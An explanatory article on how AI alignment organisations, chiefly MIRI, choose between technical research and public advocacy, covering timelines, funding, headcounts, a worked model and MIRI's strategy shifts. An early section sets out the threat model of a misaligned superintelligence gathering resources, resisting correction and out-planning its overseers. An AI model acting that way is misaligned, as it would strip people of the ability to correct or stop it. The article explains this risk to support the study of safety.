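# How AI alignment organisations choose between technical research and public communication of their risk views

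## Alignment organisations and the two kinds of work

AI alignment is the problem of making artificial intelligence systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Organisations working on it include nonprofit institutes, campaign groups, their funders, and teams inside the companies that build the most advanced systems. Many of their staff believe that AI could cause a catastrophe as large as human extinction. An organisation's risk views are what it or its staff believe about how likely such a catastrophe is, how soon it could come, and what people should do about it.

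Staff at alignment organisations who think AI is dangerous can do research that might make it safe, or they can tell the public and policymakers how dangerous they think it is. Until 2023 most of them concentrated on research and talked mainly to other researchers. Since then, public warning has become a much larger share of their work, and it is now the main work of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest institutes in the field.

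### Why some researchers expect a catastrophe

Developers train modern AI systems rather than writing goals into them by hand. They adjust billions of internal numbers until a system's outputs score well on some measure, and then test how it behaves. A system that scores well may have learned the goal its developers intended, or a different goal that led to the same behaviour in training but would lead to other behaviour elsewhere. Developers cannot easily distinguish these cases by testing behaviour.

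Developers can usually notice a mistaken goal in a weak system and retrain it. The fear concerns superintelligence, AI that is much more capable than humans at nearly every mental task. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more money and computing power, and harder to reach after someone switches the system off. So a superintelligence with a mistaken goal would have a reason to gather resources and resist correction, even if the goal had nothing to do with people. It would also be better than its overseers at planning and persuasion, so they would probably fail to stop it, and they would not get a second attempt.

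Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI in 2000, came to believe that a system's skill at reaching goals does not determine which goals it has. According to MIRI's 2024 strategy update, the founders first wanted to speed AI up because they assumed that greater intelligence brings greater morality. Yudkowsky then looked into the problem and decided that he had been completely wrong, and by about 2003 the organisation had turned to alignment.

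People disagree about how likely an AI catastrophe is, even when they take the risk seriously. MIRI calls human extinction the default outcome, chiefly because it thinks the science of alignment lags far behind what smarter-than-human systems would require. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, has put the odds of an AI-driven catastrophe at 10 to 20 percent. Sceptics reject the idea that AI poses an existential threat. *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) reports that some of them thought the technology too immature for that and worried more about biased and incorrect answers. These estimates affect the choice between research and public warning, because someone who puts the risk at 10 percent can believe that research will probably succeed, while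 someone who expects extinction by default mostly cannot and has more reason to look for an alternative.

### Research, outreach and lobbying

Technical alignment research is scientific work on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Some of it is mathematical, such as the foundational problems MIRI's researchers worked on from 2013 to 2018. Some is experimental, such as activation steering, in which researchers edit the numbers a language model computes as it runs and observe how its answers change.

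Technical governance research is technical work that supports policy. For example, if two countries agreed to stop training AI systems above a certain size, each would want to know that the other was complying, and researchers would have to work out what inspectors could measure and how a country might hide violations. MIRI set up a group for such questions in 2024 and describes its focus, on the *Technical Governance Team* page, as "technical research in service of governance goals". The group has drafted an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence and advised the US standards agency to add misaligned AI systems to the risks in its guidance on generative AI. The speciality is young but no longer tiny. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *AIGI Autumn Newsletter* records 80 submissions to a 2025 workshop on technical AI governance at ICML, a leading machine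 learning conference.

Outreach is the communication of risk views to people outside the research field, whether the public, journalists or policymakers. It includes books, opinion pieces, interviews, films and private briefings. In a candid message, the speaker publicly states her full risk view and preferred policy, however extreme they sound. In a moderate message, she mentions only the risks and policies she thinks the audience is ready to accept. For example, a request that AI companies publish safety reports is candid if the speaker wants nothing more, but moderate if she wants a worldwide halt.

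Speakers who choose moderation usually have the Overton window in mind, the range of opinions and policies that people can voice in public without being dismissed. Joseph Overton, a policy analyst at a libertarian think tank in Michigan, developed the idea in the 1990s. The window moves as people repeat ideas that once sounded fringe and get used to them, so a speaker can either stay within it or try to move it.

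Lobbying is narrower than outreach, since it means asking lawmakers to pass, change or reject a particular law. A researcher who tells a senator that AI might cause extinction is doing outreach, and if she then asks for a vote on a bill, she is lobbying. The distinction matters legally in the United States, where tax law limits how much a 501(c)(3) charity may lobby and forbids it to back candidates. MIRI is such a charity, and says it works with differently organised groups that are freer to do advocacy. Encode works directly on legislation, and its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, was a central figure behind SB 53, California's transparency law for advanced AI.

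### Who does the work

Independent research institutes get most of their funding from donations and choose their own research questions. MIRI, in Berkeley, California, is the most frequent example in the following sections. It does research and public outreach intended to prevent extinction from superintelligence.

Campaign groups try to change opinion and law. The Future of Life Institute organised an open letter in March 2023 calling for a pause in AI development, and it still campaigns publicly and works on policy. In *Statement* (2026), Kleinman, the institute's head of US policy, described the November 2026 midterm elections as a win for what he calls the pro-human movement.

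Funders decide which of these organisations can grow. One funder, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, makes grants to nonprofits concerned with humanity's long-term survival, including MIRI.

Alignment teams inside AI companies study the systems their employers build and sell. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has an Alignment Science team under Evan Hubinger, which researches how to train and test models so that they stay under human control. Such teams see unreleased models that outsiders do not, and they are paid by a company with an interest in what they say.

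The categories overlap a good deal. The Future of Life Institute also makes grants. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, combines research, advocacy and training for newcomers to the field.

### What the two kinds of work compete for

In late 2025 MIRI (2025) opened its first fundraiser in six years, with a target of $6 million. Donors were to give $4.4 million, and a Survival and Flourishing Fund grant would provide the other $1.6 million by matching the first donations one for one. Gifts to MIRI once paid for alignment papers, but a staff member explained to prospective donors in a discussion of the fundraiser that they have more recently paid for governance research and for a book and its launch campaign. Donors who want to fund alignment papers therefore have to give to other organisations.

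Senior people's time may be scarcer than money, since few people understand the subject well enough to do original research or to answer a hostile interviewer, and time spent on one kind of work is unavailable for the other. According to MIRI's staff pages, one researcher who joined in December 2022 to work on technical alignment now works on technical governance. Skills do not always transfer, and a commenter on MIRI's strategy update wondered whether staff recruited for technical knowledge and for optimism about solving alignment could do work that needs quite different abilities.

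Reputation is the hardest of these resources to measure. People listen to an alignment researcher's warning partly because of the research, and a warning that seems far-fetched can make them doubt the research too. MIRI openly accepted part of this risk in its 2024 communications strategy. It expected that some audiences might take it less seriously or stop inviting it in the short term, but it hoped to keep a reputation for speaking plainly. An institute that needs AI companies' goodwill to get access to their models would have more to lose by doing the same.

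The two kinds of work also help each other. Every organisation has a theory of change, an account of how its work should produce the result it wants. For technical alignment research to produce its result, researchers must find a method, developers must adopt it, and the method must still work when systems become superintelligent. All of these steps take time. Outreach could provide that time if it persuades governments to slow development. MIRI defends its outreach on roughly this ground, since it doubts that alignment research will succeed unless policy gives the field more years.

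Technical research also helps public communication, because evidence makes a warning easier to believe. Lisa Thiergart, who founded MIRI's governance team, argued in a dissenting note to the 2024 update that technical arguments, ideally backed by experiments, would do more to persuade government scientists, regulators and decision makers in AI companies than philosophical arguments addressed to the public. Campaigners who call for a halt will also eventually have to explain how anyone could enforce it, which is a question for technical governance research.

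### The public conversation up to 2026

AI risk has long been discussed in public. In its early years, MIRI co-organised an annual public conference, the Singularity Summit. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, it stopped running such events in the 2010s to concentrate on research. Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg quarrelled about AI risk in 2017. But the people who followed the arguments about AI risk in detail were mostly technical, and MIRI aimed what outreach it did at those who might contribute to the research.

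OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, which let millions of people try an advanced language model. In March 2023, more than 1,000 technologists and researchers signed the Future of Life Institute's letter calling for a six-month pause on developing the largest AI models. Few of them worked at the leading AI companies. Hinton left Google at the start of May to speak more freely.

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a 22-word statement: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed it, but no leader of Meta did. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic (Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei), along with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two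 most cited computer scientists.

Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told Roose that he had kept the sentence short so that experts who disagreed about particular risks and remedies could still sign it. He called it a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced their concerns only in private. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* page, the organisers also wanted to create common knowledge, so that worried experts and everyone else would learn how many experts were worried. To be this broad, the statement had to leave out policy, and someone who wanted a worldwide halt and someone racing to build the technology both signed it. The March letter had named a policy and drawn few company signatures, which suggests that the omission helped, though a different organiser and two more months of news may explain part of the difference.

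In the autumn, MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, attended a forum at the US Senate. The majority leader, Chuck Schumer, opened it by asking those present for their "p(doom)", the probability they assign to AI leading to a doomsday.

Three years later, AI risk is ordinary political news. In May 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #73* reported that US and Chinese leaders had discussed AI safety in Beijing. In September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning. His post drew more than 100 million views within days, while a post by a departing OpenAI researcher in May 2024, which Lichtenberg considers nearly identical, drew 6.1 million. Political spending followed the attention. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reported that one pro-regulation group spent more than $63 million in the 2026 midterms and a rival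 network spent at least $54 million.

Polls give a more mixed picture of what people fear. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 73 percent of Americans very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, though a person can be somewhat concerned about something she thinks unlikely. In an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll on which risks were high, 33 percent named human extinction, while 73 percent named the hacking of secure computers and 65 percent the loss of many jobs, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) reports that AI entered the top ten in Chapman University's yearly survey of fears for the first time, for harm to politics and the economy. An organisation that wants to talk about extinction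 now has a large and worried audience, but most of that audience is worried about other risks.

### How much time is left

Timelines, estimates of when AI of a given capability will exist, affect every part of the choice, because a research programme that needs fifteen years is of little use if superintelligence arrives in five. Recent progress has been fast. By June 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model had disproved the mathematician Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points on a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* quotes the Fields Medal winner Timothy Gowers calling it the first really clear case of AI solving "a really well-known unsolved maths problem". OpenAI released a new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, in September. AI companies also use AI to build AI. SiliconANGLE reported that month that Anthropic and OpenAI were automating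 parts of model development, and that Claude had completed an AI research experiment with minimal human input, although no company had announced a system that improves itself without people. Forecasts still vary widely. In an autumn 2023 poll of most of MIRI's researchers, the median estimate for human-level AI was nine years away and the longest was 52. MIRI has since written that it would be uncomfortable ruling out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and moderately surprised if it were still two decades off.

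## How an organisation weighs research against outreach

To choose between research and outreach, an organisation has to judge how soon advanced AI will arrive, how hard alignment is, how likely governments are to act on a warning, how much of each kind of work other organisations already do, and what its own staff are good at. Nobody can measure any of these precisely, and two organisations that agree on four of them can reasonably make opposite choices because they disagree on the fifth.

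### Timelines

An organisation that expects superintelligence in three years has as much reason to doubt a fifteen-year political campaign as a fifteen-year research programme. A treaty, for example, takes years to negotiate and more years to put into force. Such an organisation would do better with work that produces results quickly, such as tests of existing models or private briefings for officials.

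*We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) explains how Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder (formerly Open Philanthropy), reacted when the head of its AI safety and biosecurity grantmaking came to expect powerful AI sooner. The reasons for this change were rapid gains in capability, AI agents that write code, and the revenue growth of AI companies. Coefficient Giving made much larger grants for technical safety, security and fieldbuilding (recruiting and training newcomers). It also set up a team to plan for transformative AI arriving within a few years.

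In 2023, GPT-4 made some of MIRI's staff more pessimistic about timelines, and MIRI moved towards outreach. Shorter timelines increased the urgency at both organisations, but the two responded differently.

### How hard alignment is

An organisation has a strong reason to fund alignment researchers if they can probably solve alignment in the time left. MIRI thinks they are very unlikely to do so, and that most of the field works on questions that miss the core difficulty. Several commenters on its 2024 strategy update thought it was too sure of this.

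One commenter argued that researchers might solve the alignment problem within ten years, perhaps much sooner. The commenter estimated that only 10 to 20 people had ever developed an original approach, and that many of them shared the same starting assumptions. The commenter compared the field to physics in the late nineteenth century, when physicists spent decades looking for the ether, the medium they thought light travelled through, until Einstein developed a theory that didn't need it. If alignment is like that, the field could look stuck until someone finds the right concept, and donors should pay more people to start from unusual assumptions. The history shows that sudden progress is possible, but it is weaker evidence that progress will come by a given date, because people mostly remember the problems that were solved, and the physicists had no deadline.

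Another commenter, who had been arguing with MIRI about strategy since 2011, also called it overconfident but still supported something like a pause. This person put the chance of disaster from failed alignment at about half, and gave the same odds of disaster even if alignment succeeds, which seemed more than enough to justify stopping. So someone can favour a halt without believing that alignment is nearly impossible. A MIRI staff member replied that his own position did depend on that belief, and that he would be much less keen on government intervention if he thought the field would solve alignment in time.

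### Whether governments will act

Outreach that aims to halt AI development gains time only if governments eventually impose a halt. MIRI wrote in 2024 that policy efforts "seem very unlikely to save us" but that every other plan it knew of seemed less likely to work. An organisation can therefore choose outreach while expecting it to fail, if it thinks research is even less likely to succeed.

Outreach could also have value even if governments refuse to act now. MIRI's second-best goal was an "off switch", meaning the legal powers and technical means to shut down a dangerous project or freeze the whole field if policymakers later decide to. It also hoped that early policy work would set precedents that governments could build on after a serious accident. Someone who expects such an accident will value outreach more than someone who expects the first disaster to leave no chance to respond.

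The choice of policy depends on the same estimates. In December 2024, the research group Convergence compared three strategies for governing AI: cooperative development, strategic advantage for one side, and a global moratorium. It assessed each under different timelines and degrees of alignment difficulty.

### A worked illustration

The following model uses invented numbers and is only an illustration of how these three estimates combine. Suppose superintelligence is D years away. Researchers need S years on average to solve alignment, and they have the same chance of solving it in every year. In a short stretch of t years, the chance that they fail is about 1 − t/S. Multiplying this over all the stretches in D years gives a number very close to exp(−D/S), so the chance that they succeed in time is

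P = 1 − exp(−D/S)

An organisation can spend its budget on research that makes the whole field 10 percent faster, which divides S by 1.1. Or it can spend the same budget on outreach with a 5 percent chance of persuading governments to delay superintelligence by 30 years, which would add 30 to D.

If D = 10 and S = 100, alignment is very hard, and the chance of success without either project is 9.5 percent. Faster research raises it to 10.4 percent, a gain of 0.9 percentage points. Thirty extra years would raise it to 33.0 percent, a gain of 23.5 points, but the outreach has only a 5 percent chance of securing them. Its expected gain is therefore 1.2 points, which is more than the gain from faster research.

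If S is 20 years, alignment is easier and the chance of success starts at 39.3 percent. Faster research adds 3.0 points. Thirty extra years would add 47.1 points, and 5 percent of that is 2.4, so research comes out ahead. The ranking reverses because researchers who need 20 years on average would probably finish before a 30-year delay ended and have no use for the remaining years, whereas they need nearly all the extra time when alignment is very hard. With ten years left, the two projects tie when S is about 33 years.

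| Years left (D) | Mean years needed (S) | Chance with neither project | Faster research adds | Outreach adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 22.1% | 1.9 points | 3.0 points |
| 5 | 100 | 4.9% | 0.5 points | 1.2 points |
| 10 | 20 | 39.3% | 3.0 points | 2.4 points |
| 10 | 100 | 9.5% | 0.9 points | 1.2 points |
| 20 | 20 | 63.2% | 3.5 points | 1.4 points |
| 20 | 100 | 18.1% | 1.6 points | 1.1 points |

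Outreach is the better choice in both cases if five years remain, and research is better if twenty remain. A 10 percent speed-up is worth half a year of extra work over five years and two years over twenty, while the delay is worth thirty years regardless of how much time remains. But the table uses a 5 percent chance of political success throughout, and campaigners would surely have a smaller chance of changing policy in five years than in twenty.

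The comparison depends heavily on the assumed 5 percent chance that outreach succeeds. With ten years left, outreach beats research if that chance is above 3.8 percent when S is 100, or above 6.3 percent when S is 20. Nobody can estimate the odds of an international halt that precisely. An organisation that gives equal weight to the two values of S would find the options nearly tied, with research worth 1.9 points and outreach 1.8.

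The model leaves out several things that could change the answer. One is that research builds on earlier research, so the chance of success may rise from year to year, which would make the later years of a delay more valuable. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of MIRI's leaders, hold an extreme version of this view. According to MIRI, both think humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its present level of intelligence, and should first find ways to enhance human cognition. If a delay worked as they hope, and S fell from 100 to 20 once the extra years began, outreach would be worth 3.5 points instead of 1.2.

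The model also assumes that outreach either delays superintelligence by thirty years or changes nothing. It leaves out more modest results, such as a safety standard, and any harm outreach might do. In the case with ten years left and S at 100, a 6 percent chance that the campaign instead brings superintelligence five years closer, for example by setting off a race, would cancel outreach's advantage over research. The model also omits the possibility that developers ignore a working method, and the ways in which research and outreach help each other.

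One small institute also could not expect to speed up the whole field by 10 percent or to have a 5 percent chance of securing a 30-year halt. Reducing both effects by the same proportion hardly changes the ranking, but in practice the reductions would usually differ, because they depend on how many people already do each kind of work.

### How many people already do each kind of work

An extra researcher usually adds less to a crowded field than to an empty one, because earlier researchers have taken the most promising projects. The same is true of campaigners, so an organisation has to look at what others are doing before deciding where its next employee would help most.

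*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, the best recent headcount, uses organisations' websites to estimate how many full-time staff each had. By its estimates, the number of people in technical AI safety doubled from about 300 in 2022 to 600 in 2025, while the number in non-technical work grew fivefold, from about 100 to 500.

Most of the 500 do not do outreach. The largest entries are the European AI Office, with 50 staff, and the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, with 40. The organisations the author labelled "advocacy" have 79 staff in total, including 20 at the campaign group Pause AI, 10 at ControlAI and 5 at MIRI. On these figures, the field has roughly eight technical researchers for every advocate. The labels are loose, since Encode is listed under governance but works directly on legislation.

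Readers of the analysis found faults in the count. One, who worked on technical safety at a university, pointed out that it covers organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations, so it misses many academics who do the same research under another name. A member of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence thought perhaps a quarter of the centre's 25 listed staff worked on the governance of transformative AI. The technical table also lists Apart Research twice, once with 10 staff and once with 40.

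AI companies are the largest source of uncertainty in the headcount. The analysis gives OpenAI 15 technical safety staff and 10 in governance. A summary of Parmy Olson's March 2026 Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, gives her total as about 373 safety staff across four generative AI companies, around 200 of them at OpenAI. "Safety" can mean anything from alignment research to blocking abusive users, which may explain much of the gap. A broader definition would make advocates an even smaller share of the field.

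*A Genealogy of AI Safety* sorts recorded events in the field's history by type. Work on foundations and strategy fell from 67 percent of events in 2005–2013 to 6 percent in 2024–2026, while technical safety rose to about 60 percent.

### Where the money goes

Nobody has published separate totals for research and outreach funding. Manifund, a platform for small grants, comes closest with its *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which estimates how much each major funder gives to AI safety of all kinds. Its figures add up to about $566 million for 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion for 2026. The 2026 total is uncertain. It counts some money twice as it passes from one funder to another, the $200 million for one donor-advice group was a target on a web page that the group has since removed, and the OpenAI Foundation, included at $250 million, had not published a list of its grants by November.

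Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and in September 2026 it expected to pass $1 billion for the year. It approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, and more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical laboratory. The Resolution grant is about 27 times the $6 million that MIRI set out to raise in late 2025. Coefficient Giving also funds policy work, which these figures exclude, and recently hired someone to lead that work in Washington.

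Some funders lean towards restricting AI. According to Manifund, the priorities of Jaan Tallinn, the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, include speed limits, liability laws and off-switches for AI. The fund recommended $63 million in its main 2026 round, about half of it from Tallinn. Counting grants alone understates the money on the policy side because it leaves out political spending. The pro-regulation group that spent more than $63 million on the 2026 midterms, for example, does not appear among Manifund's charitable funders.

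Several funders and observers think the field has neglected public and political work. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* attributes this to researchers' and executives' years-long habit of preferring private conversations with policymakers to broad public engagement. Longview Philanthropy's *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF* describes US policy advocacy as an underfunded priority that Longview's AI team supported in 2025.

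According to Founders Pledge, a charity through which entrepreneurs donate, dozens of safety and governance organisations each decided separately whether and how to respond when Anthropic released Claude Mythos, and they duplicated work and contradicted one another in public. Founders Pledge granted $100,000 to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that is building up its communications. The response to Mythos suggests that there was a greater shortage of coordination than of organisations speaking publicly, so another organisation issuing its own statements might have added little.

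### What leaders in the field would fund next

In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for people who lead work on risks to humanity's survival, surveyed attendees and published answers from the 59 who agreed to share them. The median respondent put the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 at 25 percent. The median respondent also saw an even chance that by 2033 there would be AI that could automate more than 90 percent of jobs.

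The organisers also asked which sub-fields most needed significantly more resources, and let each person choose up to three from a list of 14. Advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and relations between China and the United States ranked highest. Technical AI safety research came tenth, with about nine of the 58 people who answered (15 percent) choosing it.

This result is about marginal resources, such as the next dollar or the next employee. Someone who thinks technical research is the most important work could still leave it off the list because it already has 600 people and most of the money. The answers fit the headcount fairly well, since advocacy has so few staff. They do not show that leaders want to cut research or think advocacy deserves the larger share.

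Wording also mattered in another survey question, about whether the community should put more or fewer resources into particular risks "on the current margin". Respondents leaned slightly towards fewer for the risk of takeover by misaligned AI, though those who expected advanced AI by 2032 leaned towards more. A commenter thought some people had assumed a fixed total, so that any increase required a cut elsewhere, while others had voted to increase everything.

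The same commenter objected to the guest list. In his view the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a set of ideas, given them memos by prominent members of the group, polled them, and presented the result as the opinion of the field's leaders. He guessed that those invited represented about 30 percent of thinking on the subject. One of the organisers accepted that the event had favoured people concerned about existential risk, but replied that attendees' votes had soon determined which memos were prominent, and that many people had probably answered the poll before reading them.

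A second critic named five groups that such a meeting could underrepresent: people close to MIRI, people close to Pause AI, academic machine learning researchers, people who study the social and multi-agent side of safety, and people close to Anthropic. An attendee judged that about two and a half of the five were decently represented. The overall effect on the vote is hard to determine, because more guests from MIRI and Pause AI would probably have raised the vote for advocacy, while more academics might have raised the vote for research.

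Attendees who wrote memos for the meeting broadly agreed that the field is more short of talented people than of money. If so, a funder cannot turn a research field into an advocacy field by redirecting grants, because someone has to be good at advocacy or willing to learn it.

### Lisa Thiergart's case for research

An organisation's comparative advantage is the work it can do while giving up the least from other work. A group of excellent mathematicians who are also passable campaigners may do more good by proving theorems, even if there is a greater need for campaigners.

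Lisa Thiergart, whom MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) names as the manager of its research programme, disagreed with MIRI's new priorities in a footnote to its January 2024 strategy update. She agreed that MIRI could help in the short term with a push for effective regulation. But she thought research was its greater comparative advantage over the medium and long term, and that MIRI should keep a substantial focus on it and hire more people to do experiments.

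She wanted MIRI to change its research and do technical work that could support regulation, such as work on safety standards. She also wanted it to use its experience with abstract theory to produce frameworks that would help with this. She thought one open question was a priority for at least the next year or two, namely how regulators can use measurements of AI systems to set rules in a scientifically sound way. She thought organisations outside the AI companies should help to answer it.

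As part of the same case, she preferred technical arguments aimed at officials and AI companies to philosophical ones aimed at the public. She thought technical arguments were scarcer in the field, and that MIRI could perhaps contribute them in a way others could not. She also expected more from influencing the companies and building an academic consensus on safety risks than from substantial regulation within one to three years.

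Her plan covers a case that the worked model omits, in which the same research might both speed up alignment and improve the odds of good policy. It also depends less on governments acting soon. Its weakest part is the hope she places in the companies. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had already publicly accepted that the risk was serious by signing the 2023 statement on extinction, yet their companies continued to build more capable systems. Better evidence might still change how they build them, such as which tests they run before a release. Later in 2024, MIRI took up part of the plan through the technical governance team she founded.

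### The objection that a research institute will fail at politics

Some readers of MIRI's strategy update were harsher. One predicted that MIRI would fail to gain much political influence but would succeed in dissuading people from technical research. This critic said the commenters applauding the new strategy probably had no political power to carry it out, though some of them might have been useful in solving the problem. If the critic is right, MIRI's outreach reduces research elsewhere, in addition to what MIRI spends on salaries. Another reader, commenting under the update, thought MIRI had already severely demoralised motivated young people by "giving up".

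A third reader replied that if the solutions really are out of reach, it is good for people to know. This reader thought an organisation should do what it believes will work, and should not continue a project it has lost faith in just to trick others into trying. The reader had also found MIRI's retreat demoralising, but intended to keep working.

Other critics worried that if MIRI staked its public message on alignment being very hard, and the field then made progress or seemed to, MIRI and its allies could lose so much trust that nobody would listen to their other warnings. The damage might also spread to everyone who calls for a pause. Another commenter answered that MIRI should say what it believes, and that people ought to trust it less if it turns out to be wrong. The MIRI staff member thought the danger was smaller than it looked, because MIRI did not rest its whole case on alignment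 being very hard. Policymakers can check fairly easily that alignment is currently unsolved and that experts disagree about how to solve it, and he did not need them to accept that a solution is generations away.

The prediction that MIRI's pessimism would discourage researchers is easier to check, at least roughly, than whether outreach gained MIRI political influence. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that the field's technical staff doubled between 2022 and 2025, a period that includes MIRI's change of strategy. MIRI clearly did not stop the field from growing, but the count cannot show how many more people would have joined if it had stayed hopeful.

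Agent foundations, the mathematical study of goal-directed systems in which MIRI specialised, has shrunk while the rest of the field has grown. The analysis lists MIRI's team of 10 in this area as closed in 2024, which leaves 8 people at three organisations. Most newcomers to the field went into experimental work on existing models. For the commenter who hopes that a few original thinkers will find the missing concept, that growth does little to make up for the loss.

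## How the Machine Intelligence Research Institute changed its strategy

MIRI has changed its main work five times since 2000. In 2024 it closed its agent foundations team, which did the kind of research MIRI had put first from 2013. MIRI regards its willingness to change as a virtue. In its January 2024 strategy update, it described itself as a group of people who care about humanity's future and share some loose intuitions about AI, and wrote that if an old belief or strategy turns out to be wrong, "we should just ditch" it.

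This attitude makes it easier to drop a plan, but people still have to notice that the plan is failing, find a better one and learn to carry it out. MIRI has at some point spent years on each of these steps.

### From speeding AI up to building a field

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI with Brian and Sabine Atkins to speed up the development of AI. They dropped that aim after Yudkowsky studied what he then called the Friendly AI problem, and MIRI turned to alignment in about 2003, roughly three years after it was founded.

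Between about 2006 and 2012, MIRI mainly tried to build communities and fields of study focused on threats to humanity's survival and general problem-solving. One of these was the rationality community, a loose network of people who want to reason and make decisions better. Before 2023, this work was probably the closest MIRI came to putting outreach first, but it mostly addressed potential researchers, not voters or governments.

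### Research first, from 2013

In 2013 MIRI made agent foundations its focus and also tried to help the young alignment field outside MIRI start well. In the same decade it stopped holding public conferences to concentrate on research. MIRI names no event that prompted this in its own history. One plausible reason is that people who had become worried about AI could do little about it until someone turned their worry into well-defined research problems.

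MIRI's research soon changed. A MIRI newsletter that the Future of Life Institute reposted announced a 2016 strategy update on how MIRI had revised its research plans "in light of recent developments". MIRI had also just uploaded nine talks from its CSRBAI series, including one by Jessica Taylor on alignment for advanced machine learning systems. So it was already paying attention to machine learning before 2017, when it made a new, engineering-heavy set of research directions its main focus.

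In December 2020 Nate Soares wrote that this research push had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep their main efforts there. They reached this conclusion after three to four years. They had to rely on their own judgement, because no experiment can show that a line of research will never succeed.

MIRI treats its failure as one sign among several that alignment is extremely hard, and it thinks the rest of the field has also made far too little progress. A commenter on its 2024 communications strategy distrusted MIRI's judgement about AI more generally, saying that Yudkowsky had expected a small group to write a program that would improve itself into general intelligence, had mocked the neural-network approach that later succeeded, and had played down the importance of computing power. If that is right, MIRI's failure may reflect the approach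 it chose more than the difficulty of alignment. Slow progress by other researchers would be better evidence that alignment is hard, but MIRI's assessment of their work relies on the same judgement the commenter questioned.

### Two years without a main plan

MIRI had nothing ready to replace the research it had lost faith in. Soares described the organisation at the end of 2020 as regrouping and looking for plans that might still work. Over the next two years it supported its existing research programmes on a smaller scale, debated with others in the field, and explained in writing why it thought the situation looked so bad. It also helped set up a co-working space for other organisations, including Redwood Research. Yudkowsky wrote in late 2021 that he didn't see a way out "through hard work alone".

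Spending also fell, from $7.7 million in 2020 to $5.4 million in 2022, the highest and lowest yearly totals for 2019 to 2023 according to MIRI's year-end update (MIRI, 2024). Its newsletter stopped in July 2022 and resumed in April 2024 with a report on the new strategy (MIRI, 2024).

### The two updates behind the change of 2023

MIRI had long known that governments could in principle agree to stop building smarter-than-human AI, but it thought such an agreement would be very hard to reach and enforce. Until recently, it therefore had much more hope in a technical solution, despite the lack of progress. Because both routes looked unlikely to work, fairly small changes in its estimates could change which one looked more promising. In 2023 MIRI became less hopeful about the technical route and more hopeful about the political one.

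The language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 impressed some of MIRI's staff more than they had expected. These staff found it more plausible that someone could build an AI capable of destroying the world with few or no further advances in algorithms. If developers mostly need to train larger versions of their existing models, alignment researchers can't count on having extra time while developers search for new algorithms.

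The public's response made MIRI more hopeful. In February 2023 Yudkowsky gave an interview to Bankless, a cryptocurrency podcast, and its reception pleasantly surprised MIRI. In March TIME published his article *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*. The Future of Life Institute's open letter that month asked for a six-month pause, but Yudkowsky wanted an indefinite worldwide moratorium on new large training runs, the computations that produce the most advanced models, under an enforceable international agreement.

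Yudkowsky's article was the most viewed page on TIME's website for a week, and MIRI reported that it prompted some worried questions at a White House press briefing. He had written in the article that many non-specialists reacted quite reasonably when they first heard about AI risk, which was better than he and his colleagues had expected.

Page views measure attention, and many people read alarming articles they disagree with. The questions at the White House are somewhat better evidence, since they show that at least one journalist thought the subject belonged in political news. MIRI's belief that people responded sensibly rests mainly on its own impressions, and people who contact an institute after an interview are unlikely to be typical listeners. The effect of Yudkowsky's appearances is also hard to separate from that of other events that spring. MIRI itself described as pivotal the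 public statements of Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the Center for AI Safety's May statement on extinction. MIRI therefore had good evidence that more people were ready to listen, but weaker evidence that its own outreach was the reason.

MIRI needed to know whether there was an audience for its views before it turned to public communication, so evidence of one may have been enough for its decision. By late 2023, senators were taking notes on the probability of an AI catastrophe. MIRI wrote that it would not have predicted this at the beginning of the year.

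### From decision to announcement

MIRI started acting on its new strategy before announcing it. Yudkowsky gave a TED talk, and he and Soares appeared on several podcasts. Gretta Duleba began full-time as communications manager in September 2023. The next month, MIRI announced that Malo Bourgon had become its chief executive.

MIRI's description of itself changed more slowly. In *Written statement*, submitted to the Senate forum on 29 November, Bourgon (2023) introduced MIRI as a research nonprofit and said that "we study the technical challenges" of making smarter-than-human AI safe. In January 2024, he announced that policy and communications would probably be a higher priority than research.

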